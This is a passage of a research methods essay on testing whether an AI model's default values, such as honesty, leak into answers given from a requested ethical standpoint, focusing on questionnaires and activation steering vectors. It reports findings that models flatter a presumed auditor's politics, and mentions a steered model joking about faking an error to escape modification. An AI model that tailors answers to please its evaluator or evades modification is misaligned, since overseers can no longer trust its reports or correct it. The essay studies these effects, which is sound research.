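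A forced-choice dilemma is closer to the advice that a leakage test is about. One example is "A friend asks whether you enjoyed his wedding speech. You found it dull. Do you (A) tell him so or (B) say you enjoyed it?" The percentage of answers choosing each option is easy to compare before and after a shift. Without the two options, the question is closer to ordinary use, but somebody has to classify the free-text replies. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had two people sort free-text verdicts on personal conflicts into five categories of blame, and the two agreed on only 66% of them. When the only question was whether the narrator was to blame, agreement rose to 89%. For the wedding speech, coders probably can't reliably make a finer distinction than whether a reply recommends the truth or the lie.

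### Results that change with the method

These measures share a serious weakness because their results can depend on details that should not matter. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models 180 survey questions while reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the average answers of 15 countries. In another experiment, models compared cover letters written to express different cultural values. Requiring the models to give an explanation before the rating significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

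In their most striking example, Khan and colleagues retested an earlier finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They reproduced the general pattern when the model had to state a preference, but when they added a neutral option, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. They conclude that such preferences are largely a product of the question format. But the forced choice may reveal a slight leaning that the neutral option masks, or the model may have learned to answer "no preference" on sensitive subjects. Whichever explanation is right, a researcher who used only one format would have reported a very different result from one who used only the other.

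The scoring rule can matter as much as the question. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six versions of a model that differed only in the last stretch of text used before instruction training, and tested them for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They scored agreement from the probabilities the model gave to the answers, with and without chat formatting, and from the answers it wrote. The ranking of the six versions changed with the scoring method. Tests of personality and values also showed no consistent direction, and Lu and colleagues treated both results as null. Their main finding, about refusals of harmful requests, did hold up under two ways of detecting a refusal. The models had only a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave more consistently.

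Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models' moral verdicts on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4–13% disagreement the models showed when they repeated the same task. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Changing the instructions had the largest effect, with only 35.7% of cases receiving the same verdict under all three sets of instructions. Some of that disagreement arose because one set produced free text, which is hard to classify, but even two structured versions agreed only 67.6% of the time.

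An unrelated conversation beforehand can also change the values a model reports. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, gave 21 models the Portrait Values Questionnaire after short chats about subjects such as chess, grammar or jokes. They measured how consistently each model ranked the ten values. The correlation between rankings across topics was 0.84 for the most stable model, but only 0.17 for one of the large Llama 2 models. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

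### Deference to the presumed auditor

A model's answers may also depend on who it takes the questioner to be. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 opinion-poll questions that divide American voters. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell to 14–43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. Presenting the questioner as a progressive Democrat raised the share to only 85–93%. On a finer measure of distance from each party's voters, the conservative introduction had about eight times the effect of the progressive one.

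To explain the asymmetry, the researchers took the 30 most partisan questions and asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. When the questioner gave no introduction, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. When asked who the questioner was, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that political audits partly measure deference to a presumed left-leaning auditor.

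One objection is that the models treat "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. The researchers reply that the models predicted the questioner wanted a Democratic answer even when the prompt contained no such phrase. They add that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right (r = 0.80), whereas models committed to their default views should resist an instruction. The second reply is weak because a model that starts further left has further to go to reach a conservative answer, so models that simply followed the instruction would show the same correlation. The correlation also rests on only six models. The first reply is better, but the researchers acknowledge that a model's report of what someone wants to hear may not describe what produced its answer. They also accept that instruction-following almost certainly plays some part.

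Deference to the presumed questioner matters for a leakage test even if it explains only some of the effect. If a shift towards honesty makes a model less eager to please, its default answers might change because it has stopped deferring, not because it gives honesty more weight. Repeating the questions with several questioners would help separate these two causes. In a smaller experiment, introducing the questioner as a student doing homework or a retiree filling in a survey had little effect, so introductions like these are suitable starting points.

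### How far the instability matters

These problems affect a leakage test less than an audit, because the test measures a change in a score rather than its level. If a certain order of options always adds ten points to a model's honesty score, the researcher removes those points by subtracting the score before the shift from the score after it. Khan and colleagues say that their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid, and that values may be stable in particular circumstances.

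However, the subtraction works only if the bias stays constant. A shift that made a model more agreeable would raise its score on every item of the form "honesty is important", whether or not its values changed. Half of the items should therefore be worded so that agreement counts against honesty. The Political Compass Test lacks this balance. Törnberg and Schimmel classified 36 of its propositions as right-wing and only 20 as left-wing, so a respondent who tends to agree scores as right-wing.

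Other safeguards are easy to add. The researcher can shuffle the options, ask each question many times, and use at least one forced-choice and one free-text format. Kovač and colleagues put each questionnaire item in a separate copy of the conversation so earlier answers could not influence later ones. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the analysis in advance and having someone try to overturn the result by changing the method. A sensible rule is to count a value as shifted only if it moved in the same direction in every format.

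When a model's answer to a question keeps changing, it is better to ask the question more times than to discard it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that instability was concentrated in morally ambiguous cases. Many open questions are ambiguous in the same way, so discarding the unstable ones would remove the cases where default values can influence the answer most.

### The manipulation check and the comprehension check

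The manipulation check tests whether the shift changed the model's default values as intended. Its items should not ask the model to adopt a standpoint, and they should not overlap with the test questions or the material used to create the shift. The denominator of the leakage ratio also reflects the shift, but it uses only the model's default answers to the test questions, which could change because the model learned something about those stories. The comprehension check tests whether the model still understands the requested standpoint. The items below would suit a shift towards honesty, with hedonistic act utilitarianism as the requested standpoint.

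| Check | Example item | Expected result after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation: target value | The wedding-speech dilemma | More answers recommend the truth |
| Manipulation: reversed item | "A kind lie is often better than a painful truth." Do you agree? | Less agreement |
| Manipulation: other values | The standard questionnaires | Little or no change |
| Comprehension: stating the theory | Does hedonistic act utilitarianism treat a lie as wrong in itself? | Still "no" |
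| Comprehension: telling theories apart | Does it matter, on this theory, that someone's wish comes true if nobody's experience is affected? | Still "no" |
| Comprehension: applying the theory | A clinic can spare either ten people or four an hour of the same pain, with no other effects. Which does the theory require? | Still the ten |

The researcher should set the pass marks in advance. For the manipulation check, the change in honesty should be clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs of the unshifted model. For the comprehension check, the score should fall by no more than that variation.

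Items that test whether the model can apply the theory should not involve honesty. If the theory required a lie in one of these items and the shifted model recommended the truth, the model might have misunderstood the theory, but its answer could equally be the leakage that the test is meant to detect. Excluding the model for that answer would hide the effect. However, items that test whether the model knows the content of the theory should mention honesty, because the shift is most likely to distort the model's understanding of the theory on that topic.

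## Shifting values with steering vectors

Steering is the easiest way to shift a model's values by degrees. A researcher can raise its strength or reverse its direction without retraining the model. It requires access to the model's activations, so researchers outside the company that built the model can use it only if the weights are public.

No published study appears to have steered a value while holding a moral theory fixed. Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) came fairly close in *Where Paths Split*, where they steered three small models between utilitarian and deontological reasoning on everyday dilemmas. But they changed the theory, which a leakage test has to keep constant. They also counted a reply as utilitarian if it mentioned utilitarianism and not deontology, so a method that only made the word "utilitarianism" more likely would have scored well. The procedure below is therefore a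 proposal. It borrows from studies that steered other things, and it keeps honesty as the target value.

### Building the vector

The first step is to collect pairs of responses to the same question, one that expresses the value and one that doesn't. For example, a colleague asks whether his report was any good, and it wasn't. One response says it wasn't, and the other praises it. A typical set has a few hundred pairs on varied subjects, and none should resemble the test questions or the manipulation check.

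The researcher then runs every response through the model, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the average for the dishonest responses from the average for the honest ones. The difference is the steering vector. Subtracting removes what the two sets have in common but keeps any systematic difference between them, so if the honest responses are also blunter, the "honesty" vector will include bluntness.

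Some researchers carefully match the texts they contrast to find a steering vector, so that unrelated differences cancel out. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, studied models that play the user when developers test a chatbot. To find a direction that separates the user's role from the assistant's, they had a model reflect on each of 720 real conversations twice, once from each side, so the topic was the same in both. For some of its vectors, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* compares moral wrongs with breaches of convention in the same format, so that the effect of rule-breaking itself cancels out. For an honesty vector, the honest and dishonest responses should match in length, politeness and confidence.

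The next choice is which layer to steer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found the range of layers where steering reliably changed the target behaviour and picked a layer near the centre of that range. This layer was close to halfway through the network in all three of their models. Jeong and colleagues found that their vector worked best in a narrow band of layers, from 11 to 13.

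Steering can fail at the layer where honest and dishonest activations are easiest to tell apart. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, found that on one model their vectors improved compliance with an organisation's values at layer 16 but not at layer 27, where a classifier did best. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built vectors for 50 behaviours and found no correlation between how far apart the two sets of activations were and how well the vector worked (r = −0.045). It seems safer to try several layers on a few spare honesty questions and choose the one with the clearest effect.

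### A calculation in two dimensions

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they contain only two. The first tracks honesty and the second formality, though the researcher doesn't know what either one tracks. Two honest responses have activations (4, 3) and (6, 5), which average (5, 4). Two dishonest responses have activations (0, 2) and (2, 0), which average (1, 1). The difference between the averages is (4, 3). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the steering vector v = (0.8, 0.6).

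Steering replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Suppose that the model's activations on the widow question are (1, 2) whether or not the user requests a standpoint. With no standpoint, each extra unit of honesty adds 5 percentage points to the share of replies that advise telling her the truth, and formality makes no difference. When the model answers as an act utilitarian, honesty adds only 1 point per unit, but formality adds 2, perhaps because formal replies tend to appeal to rules.

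| α | Activations | Advise the truth, no standpoint | Advise the truth, act utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | (−3, −1) | 30% | 10% |
| 0 | (1, 2) | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | (5, 5) | 70% | 30% |

The leakage ratio is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5, in both directions. However, 6 of the 10 points came from formality, and without them the ratio would be 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2. The difference of 0.3 is the error B/D described earlier, with B = 6 and D = 20.

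Steering in both directions doesn't reveal the error, because formality rises and falls with honesty. Matching the original responses for formality would have prevented the error. Steering with a separate formality vector, (0, 1), would at least reveal it, since at a strength of 5 this would raise the utilitarian answers by 10 points and leave the default answers unchanged.

### Running every setting with and without the standpoint

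A reasonable design has five steering strengths (two negative, zero and two positive) and four prompts: no standpoint, the short instruction, the long instruction, and an equally long instruction to answer from the model's own considered view. With 40 questions and 100 replies per question for each of the 20 combinations, the researcher needs 80,000 replies, which is feasible for a small model. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 per model.

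Negative strengths help distinguish a real change in honesty from general damage. A real change should reverse when the vector is reversed, whereas damage would push the answers towards 50% in either direction. In one of Jeong and colleagues' experiments, the requests a model wrote without steering scored 1.51 out of 5 for how much they read like a real user's. Steering towards the user role raised the score to 3.76, and steering away lowered it to 1.05. The drop is smaller than the rise because the lowest possible score is 1.

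The same α may produce different shifts under different prompts. When Mittal and colleagues added a list of the relevant values to the prompt, the best strength for one version of their vector rose from 4 to 24 on a Qwen model but changed less on the other two models. A long prompt may dampen the effect of steering, or it may let the model tolerate stronger steering. The own-view instruction is there to detect dampening.

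The researcher must also choose which words to steer. Jeong et al. and Ong et al. added their vectors at every word of the prompt and the reply. An honesty vector added this way could distort how the model processes the instruction. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* starts steering at the last position of the prompt, which leaves the processing of earlier words intact. That seems preferable for a leakage test, and trying both would show whether the choice matters.

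### Choosing the strength

If α is too small, the default values hardly move and the shift fails its manipulation check, and if it is too large, the model stops giving sensible answers. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20 on Llama 3.1 8B. The target trait became more pronounced at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, approaching zero at the highest strengths. Across all trials, relevance averaged 44 out of 100, compared with about 80 for models that received an ordinary prompt. This average includes strengths too high for practical use, so it overstates how much relevance is lost with careful steering.

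Researchers can't copy a value of α from another study. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) notes that quality depends heavily on both the coefficient and the length of the vector, and studies use different scales. Jeong and colleagues express α as a fraction of the activations' length and stop at 0.3 because stronger steering degraded the simulated user. Mittal and colleagues use another scale, on which their best values were as high as 64.

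For each vector, Ong and colleagues found the widest range of strengths at which the text did not degenerate, and tested five evenly spaced values within it. A leakage test needs a stricter upper limit, because a model could still write fluent prose when it no longer understands utilitarianism. The lower limit could be the weakest strength that passes the manipulation check, and the upper limit the strongest that passes both the comprehension check and a test of general ability. The researcher should set both limits before seeing any answers to the test questions. Otherwise, they could easily choose the strength that gave the most interesting ratio.

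Sometimes the lower limit will exceed the upper one, which makes the vector useless. Collecting more pairs may help. Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples could be applied more strongly before quality collapsed, although they illustrate this with only one persona, a vegan.

### Steering that overrides the instruction

A steering strength that leaves the prose intact can still weaken the model's response to its instructions. Jeong and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 9B play a confused student in conversations with a maths tutor and compared it with real students. The table shows how often four behaviours appeared in the students' messages.

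| Behaviour | Real students | Unsteered model | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Clarification question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

The researchers report that the steered model exaggerated the instructed behaviour by 17.9 percentage points on average, relative to real students. Steering added only about 11 of those points. The unsteered model was already about 7 points too high by the same average, mainly because it asked twice as many questions as real students did. Steering also brought the rate of misunderstandings much closer to the real one. The overshoot is clearest for doubt and mistakes.

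Their results on individual profiles matter more for leakage, because steering towards users in general partly removed the traits of the particular user in the prompt. When the prompt described a particular student's writing style, the simulated conversations scored 3.49 out of 5 for similarity to the real ones. The score fell to 3.20 with the strongest steering. A judge model also ranked four versions of each conversation, one per steering strength, by how distinctly they expressed features of the profile. The most strongly steered version came last 38% of the time for writing style and 39% for interaction style, compared with 25% expected by chance.

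*The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives an example of steering in the opposite direction, towards a model's default assistant role. Llama 3.3 70B was prompted to play a bitter cyberbully and describe what it would do. Without steering, it planned fake accounts in the first person, but with steering it observed that successful people can be annoying online and that some people might respond with negative comments. This change is useful for preventing abuse, but the model had largely stopped playing the role.

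In a leakage test, the same effect would be easy to mistake for leakage. If a strong honesty vector overrode the instruction, a model that had followed the instruction by advising the friend to lie would now advise him to tell the truth, and the ratio would approach 1.

Comparing the ratio across strengths should help separate the two explanations. If the ratio is 0.1 at the weakest usable strength and 0.8 at the strongest, overriding is the likelier explanation. Leakage would more plausibly give similar ratios at all strengths, though it might not. However, the denominator is small at weak strengths, which makes the ratio erratic there. A more direct check is to give the steered model an instruction unrelated to honesty, such as to apply the rules of an invented board game, and see whether it complies. The researcher should discard any strength at which it doesn't.

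### Side effects on other behaviours

Ong and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on what else changes when a model is steered. They steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, on 96 prompts. Another model scored each reply on 67 behaviours, from concision to the disclosure of uncertainty. For each pair of steered and scored behaviours, the researchers estimated how much the scored behaviour changed as the steering grew stronger.

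Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, so steering towards one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation: steering tended to make replies more elaborate or more terse, whatever behaviour it targeted.

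This is a problem for a leakage test because a more elaborate utilitarian answer may consider more consequences, including some that favour honesty. Steering can also change the tone. In one example from *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), an unsteered Llama model soberly declines to fake an error to escape modification, while the steered version jokes about being perfect. Researchers should therefore record the length and style of answers as well as the verdicts.

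The effects were often asymmetric. When two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. On the smallest model, for example, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No measure of how similar two vectors are can predict this, because similarity is the same in both directions. Ong and colleagues' best measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. An honesty vector that is nearly perpendicular to a refusal vector may therefore still change how often the model refuses.

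They also built a forecaster that used only unsteered text. For the effects it predicted to be largest, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The forecaster could help a researcher decide what to check, but for a single honesty vector, measuring the side effects is simpler. The scores warrant some caution because, although a second judge model agreed closely with the first, human raters confirmed the first judge's ordering for only four of fifteen selected behaviours.

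### Values that move together

Even a good vector is likely to change some other values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values around a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 20 of these values using seven methods, and compared the similarity of each pair of vectors with the distance between the two values on the circle.

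Four of the methods start from the difference between two sets of activations. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B (before instruction tuning), their correlations with Schwartz's theory ranged from 0.27 to 0.51, with 0.46 for the simple subtraction of averages described above. The other three methods adjust the vector until the desired answers become more likely. Their vectors changed the target value about as well as those from the first four methods, but their correlations were between 0.03 and 0.12, and none was statistically significant.

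Abootorabi and colleagues then steered towards each value and measured the other 19. The methods that matched the circle better tended to raise neighbouring values and lower opposing ones, while the optimised vectors had less predictable effects. This favours subtracting averages in a leakage test, since the researcher at least knows which other values to watch. But the transfer results come from base models, and a leakage test needs a model that follows instructions. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, the correlation for simple subtraction fell from 0.46 to 0.24.

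Even predictable movement in other values complicates the test. If a vector for benevolence also raises universalism, a change in the utilitarian answers could come from either, and the ratio describes both values together. The theory also does not fully predict this movement. The distance between two values on a circle is the same in both directions, so it cannot account for the asymmetric effects that Ong and colleagues found.

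Mittal and colleagues tried to separate values more sharply, using 21 organisational values such as confidentiality and innovation. They first contrasted responses that followed all the values relevant to a scenario with responses that violated them. This produced almost the same vector for every value, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. Their alternative, value-isolating activation steering (VIAS), contrasts two responses to the same scenario. The prompt for the first lists all the relevant values, and the prompt for the second leaves out the target value. They kept a pair only if a judge model found that the first response complied with the target value and the second did not, while both complied with at least half of the other values.

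The vectors became much more distinct, with average absolute similarities of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.45 in the three models, but their effects did not. The researchers divided the improvement in compliance with the target value by the average size of the change in the other values, and got −0.53, −0.14 and 0.45. The negative results mean that steering reduced compliance with the target value in two models, so a vector like that would fail the manipulation check.

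VIAS was more successful at raising overall compliance. When it was combined with a prompt listing the values, the models complied with every relevant value in 70% to 75% of scenarios, compared with 61% to 72% for the prompt alone, though the gains on two of the three models were not statistically significant. Its method of building pairs is the useful part for a leakage test. However, the method rejects most candidates, keeping only 384 of about 2,965 pairs for one model, and the resulting vector may capture obedience to a request for honesty more than the model's own honesty.

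### Controls

Researchers should test several random vectors with every prompt, because a single one might be unusual. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five and *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* uses ten. In the second study, large random vectors lowered scores for utilitarian reasoning more than for Kantian reasoning in all three models. An honesty vector could therefore appear to shift a model away from utilitarianism when any large vector would have done so.

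The same study shows why random vectors are not enough. It builds a vector for each theory by taking the model's average activations at the end of a prompt asking it to apply that theory and subtracting the average for a neutral request. It then scores answers to new dilemmas from 0 to 1 on how well they apply each theory. Naming a theory in the prompt raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, and the two changes together came to between 0.75 and 1 point. The vectors moved both scores in the same direction, and at the main strengths the choice of vector made a difference of at most a few hundredths of a point. Some pairs of answers were identical word for word. Most of each vector amounted to a general request to apply some ethical theory, and only 5% to 8% of its squared length distinguished the two theories.

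An honesty vector might similarly represent being moral in general. To find out, researchers can build a vector for a competing value by the same method and compare the two. Kindness is a good choice for the widow case because it favours the lie. If the honesty and kindness vectors both make the model more likely to recommend the truth, the honesty vector has not isolated honesty. The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so this failure isn't inevitable. A vector for an unrelated trait, such as formality, is still worth including to catch errors like the one in the toy calculation.

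Multiple-choice questions also need a control for answer labels. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* reports a standardised steering effect of 4.94 with the original answer labels, about zero with the labels reversed, and 5.49 with answers that had no such labels. One explanation is that the vector contained both the intended meaning and a preference for a particular letter, and the two cancelled out when the labels were reversed. Shuffling the labels when both building and testing the vector should reduce the problem.

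Finally, the researcher should repeat a test of general ability and the comprehension check at every strength and in both directions, while the vector is active. School arithmetic is a good test of general ability here because a utilitarian has to add up consequences. The comprehension check is still needed because a model could pass the arithmetic test and misstate the theory. A model may tolerate more steering towards honesty than away from it, so the usable range may not be symmetrical.

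## Checking whether a steering vector isolates the model's own values

An honesty vector can pass every check described so far and still change more than the model's own values. To answer as an act utilitarian, a model has to work out how much honesty matters to an act utilitarian. It may represent this along the same internal direction as how much it values honesty by default. If so, steering changes both, and the model's answers as an act utilitarian will change even if its default values never leak into them.

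Suppose that one number in the activations, the honesty weight, determines how strongly a reply favours telling the truth. The model sets it to 6 when it isn't asked to take a standpoint. Hedonistic act utilitarianism gives honesty no weight in itself, so a model without leakage sets it to 0 when asked to take that standpoint. A model with leakage might set it to 3, half its default.

| | No standpoint | Act utilitarian, no leakage | Act utilitarian, with leakage |
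|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Default value raised by 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Steering adds 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

If the answers change in proportion to the honesty weight, raising the default value gives the correct leakage ratios, 0 and 0.5. Steering gives a ratio of 1 for both models, because it adds 2 to whichever honesty weight the model is using. This breaks the exclusion restriction, since steering changes the utilitarian answer without going through the default values. Matching the original responses for length or tone wouldn't help, because the vector already changes only honesty, but it does so for whoever the model is speaking for.

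### Separating own values from prompted ones

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models express their own values and prompted values through the same mechanism. The researchers collected 26,334 opening questions relevant to Schwartz's ten basic values from real conversations with chatbots. Models answered them once with an empty system prompt and once with an instruction in the system prompt to prioritise a particular value, such as stimulation. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. The researchers then subtracted average activations, as in the previous section, to get two vectors for each value, one for the model's own expression of it and one for the prompted expression.

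The two vectors for a value pointed partly in the same direction. To find out what each could do alone, the researchers removed the overlap. For the own-value vector, the formula is

v(own only) = v(own) − [v(own) · v(prompted) ÷ v(prompted) · v(prompted)] × v(prompted)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, if v(own) is (3, 1) and v(prompted) is (2, 2), both dot products are 8, so the fraction is 1 and the own-only vector is (1, −1). This is perpendicular to (2, 2), so adding it to the activations doesn't move them along the prompted vector at all. Swapping the two vectors in the formula gives the prompted-only vector.

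The table shows how much steering with each vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores on the English version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, averaged over the ten values. In one format the model chose from six fixed answers, and in the other it replied freely and GPT-4o scored the reply from 0 to 10.

| Vector | Fixed answers | Free replies |
|---|---|---|
| Own | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
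| Own only | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Prompted only | +1.31 | +0.52 |

With fixed answers, the own-only vector kept 12% of the original effect, while the prompted-only vector kept 54%. In Korean, the own-only vector lowered the scores. But with free replies, it kept just over half of its effect and did slightly better than the prompted-only vector, so its weakness depends on the answer format. Removing the overlap also shortens a vector, so part of any drop in effect comes from the reduced length unless the researcher raises the steering strength to compensate.

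The main reason for the weakness seems to be that most of the meaning is in the part that the own and prompted vectors share. Han and colleagues found that the shared directions for the ten values were arranged roughly as Schwartz's circle predicts, while the differences between own and prompted vectors were not. The own-only part has more to do with context and wording. When the target was achievement, frequent words under own-only steering included "provide", "consider" and "term", compared with "achieve", "excellence" and "goal" under prompted-only steering. Steering with the own-only part may therefore change the subject of a reply more than the values it expresses.

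Subtracting the overlap can also hide leakage. If a model's own honesty leaks into its answers whenever it voices someone else's values, the activations behind its prompted replies would contain traces of its own values, and these would be part of the overlap. Removing the overlap would then remove the route by which the values leak. If the own-only vector left the utilitarian answers unchanged, this could mean either that there was no leakage or that the vector could no longer affect it. The full vector has the opposite fault, because it can change the answers even in a model that never leaks. An own-only vector is still worth trying, since if it passed the manipulation check and also changed the utilitarian answers, this would be somewhat better evidence of leakage than the same result from the full vector.

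The prompted vectors also capture a tendency to follow instructions. For each value, the researchers subtracted the own vector from the prompted one. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Steering along their average made models follow instructions more closely, including some unrelated to values. A vector built from replies that a model was told to make honest would therefore mix honesty with obedience, the risk already noted for VIAS.

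Building the vector from replies given without any such instruction is better, but even these replies may not isolate the model's values. A question about charity will elicit benevolent replies more often than one about tax, so an "own benevolence" vector could partly represent the topic of the conversation. Comparing replies to the same question avoids this problem.

### One preference vector for seven personas

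*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that different personas share internal machinery. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemma-3-27B to choose which of two tasks to do, such as a maths problem or a piece of fiction, and gave each task a score that fitted the choices. They then trained a linear formula to predict the scores from the model's activations. The formula's weights form a direction they call the preference vector. They trained the formula only on the model's default behaviour, with no persona in the prompt.

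To steer a choice, they added the vector to the words describing one task and subtracted it from the words describing the other. Between the two extreme settings, the chance that the model picked the favoured task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction had no effect. They repeated this with six personas: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and a sadist called Damien Kross. The same vector raised the chance from about 0.05 to 0.95 on average, and by at least 0.81 for every persona.

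The sadist persona's scores correlated negatively with the default ones (r = −0.15), yet the formula trained on the default behaviour still predicted them to some extent (r = 0.24). The researchers also wrote harmful and harmless replies into the conversation. The formula rated the harmless replies higher by default and the harmful ones higher under the sadist prompt, though in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B the gap shrank but did not reverse. The direction therefore seems to represent, at least in part, whatever the current persona prefers.

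The toy example's problem also arises in a real model, where steering with the default preference vector changed every persona's choices. The personas may share a way of representing preferences, so that steering changes the preferences of whichever one is active. This explanation is simpler than the default preferences leaking into every persona, which a researcher might otherwise infer.

Gilg and colleagues argue against another explanation, that the vector makes the model obey its persona prompt. They could steer the sadist persona into choosing helpful tasks, which goes against its prompt. An obedience vector should have pushed it towards the harmful task, whichever task they steered towards. Steering also worked nearly as well when the persona prompt was in an earlier message. They accept that these results don't rule out other explanations, such as the vector making a task more salient.

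A researcher can't assume that either steering or the shared-machinery problem carries over to a large model. In a pilot on Qwen-3.5-122B, the formula predicted preferences slightly better than it had in Gemma (r = 0.95 versus 0.87 at the compared layers), but steering changed the chance of picking the favoured task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering did not fix this. The pilot used only ten pairs of tasks and six layers, and Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only some of its parts. Steering along a single direction tends to be weaker in such models.

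The sharing may also be weaker when the persona comes from fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist and tested whether a formula trained on the default model could predict the sadist's preferences, and the reverse. The correlations were −0.10 and 0.05, compared with 0.4 to 0.7 for typical pairs of prompted personas in Gemma. But in Llama 3.1 8B, a formula trained on the ordinary model helped predict the preferences of eleven fine-tuned characters. The near-zero result could be due to the model, the extreme persona or the training method. Prompted personas matter more for a leakage test, because the user requests the standpoint in the prompt. However, the steering results for prompted personas come from one model and concern choices between tasks, which are quite different from judgments such as whether to tell a widow the truth.

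### Steering under two opposed standpoints

The same preference vector had a different effect when the model gave open-ended answers instead of choosing between two tasks. It made the sadist more sadistic and the contrarian more contrarian. A judge model's average rating of the sadist's evilness rose from 3.14 to 4.9, while the default persona stayed at the bottom of the scale at every steering strength. Some of the rise may have come from overcoming the model's refusal to play the sadist. In one example, when asked what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered model declined the role and recommended empathy.

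A vector that amplifies the active persona is useless for a leakage test, because a change in the utilitarian answers might only mean that the model has become a more zealous utilitarian. The check proposed here is meant to detect such vectors by steering under two standpoints that disagree about the target value. For honesty, one standpoint could rank truthfulness above kindness and the other could rank it below. The test questions would be dilemmas like the wedding speech, chosen so that the share of replies that recommend telling the truth isn't near 0% or 100% under either standpoint before steering. The figures below show this share and are invented.

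| Effect of the vector | Truthfulness first | Kindness first |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 70% | 30% |
| Adds honesty under any standpoint | 85% | 45% |
| Amplifies the requested standpoint | 85% | 15% |
| Damages the model | 60% | 40% |

Testing under the truthfulness standpoint alone can't distinguish a vector that adds honesty from one that amplifies the standpoint. Testing under the kindness standpoint as well distinguishes them, because there the two vectors move the answers in opposite directions.

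A real vector will probably do some of both. If *a* is the change under the truthfulness standpoint and *b* the change under the kindness standpoint, then (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2 estimates how much honesty the vector adds regardless of standpoint, and (*a* − *b*) ÷ 2 estimates how much it amplifies the standpoint. With changes of +20 and −4 points, these are 8 and 12, so the vector amplifies the standpoint more than it adds honesty. The amplification figure is negative if the vector causes general damage or weakens the model's response to instructions. As before, reversing the vector helps distinguish damage from the other effects.

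The result may depend on where the researcher adds the vector. When Gilg and colleagues added their vector to the words describing a task, it pushed every persona towards that task, even though the personas had different preferences. An honesty vector added only to the words "tell her the truth" could likewise push both standpoints towards honesty, whatever the vector represents. The researcher should therefore apply the vector throughout the reply, without singling out the words of either option.

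The two standpoints also have to be distinct enough. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B statements written from the viewpoints of people with various beliefs and looked for the activations most characteristic of each. Five ethical outlooks, including utilitarianism and moral nihilism, shared 17.6% of the final layer's activations, the largest overlap of any group they studied. Political outlooks had the most activations of their own. The model was only reading the statements, so the same overlap may not occur when it answers from those outlooks. Still, it would be sensible to confirm that the unsteered answers differ clearly between the two standpoints, and perhaps to try the check on political standpoints first.

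Pushing both sets of answers towards honesty doesn't prove leakage. In the toy example, steering added 2 to the honesty weight under any standpoint, even in the model that had no leakage. A vector that merely made the words "tell her" more likely would also pass the check. The check can therefore rule out a vector that mainly amplifies, but can't show that the vector acts on the default values.

### Removing a direction

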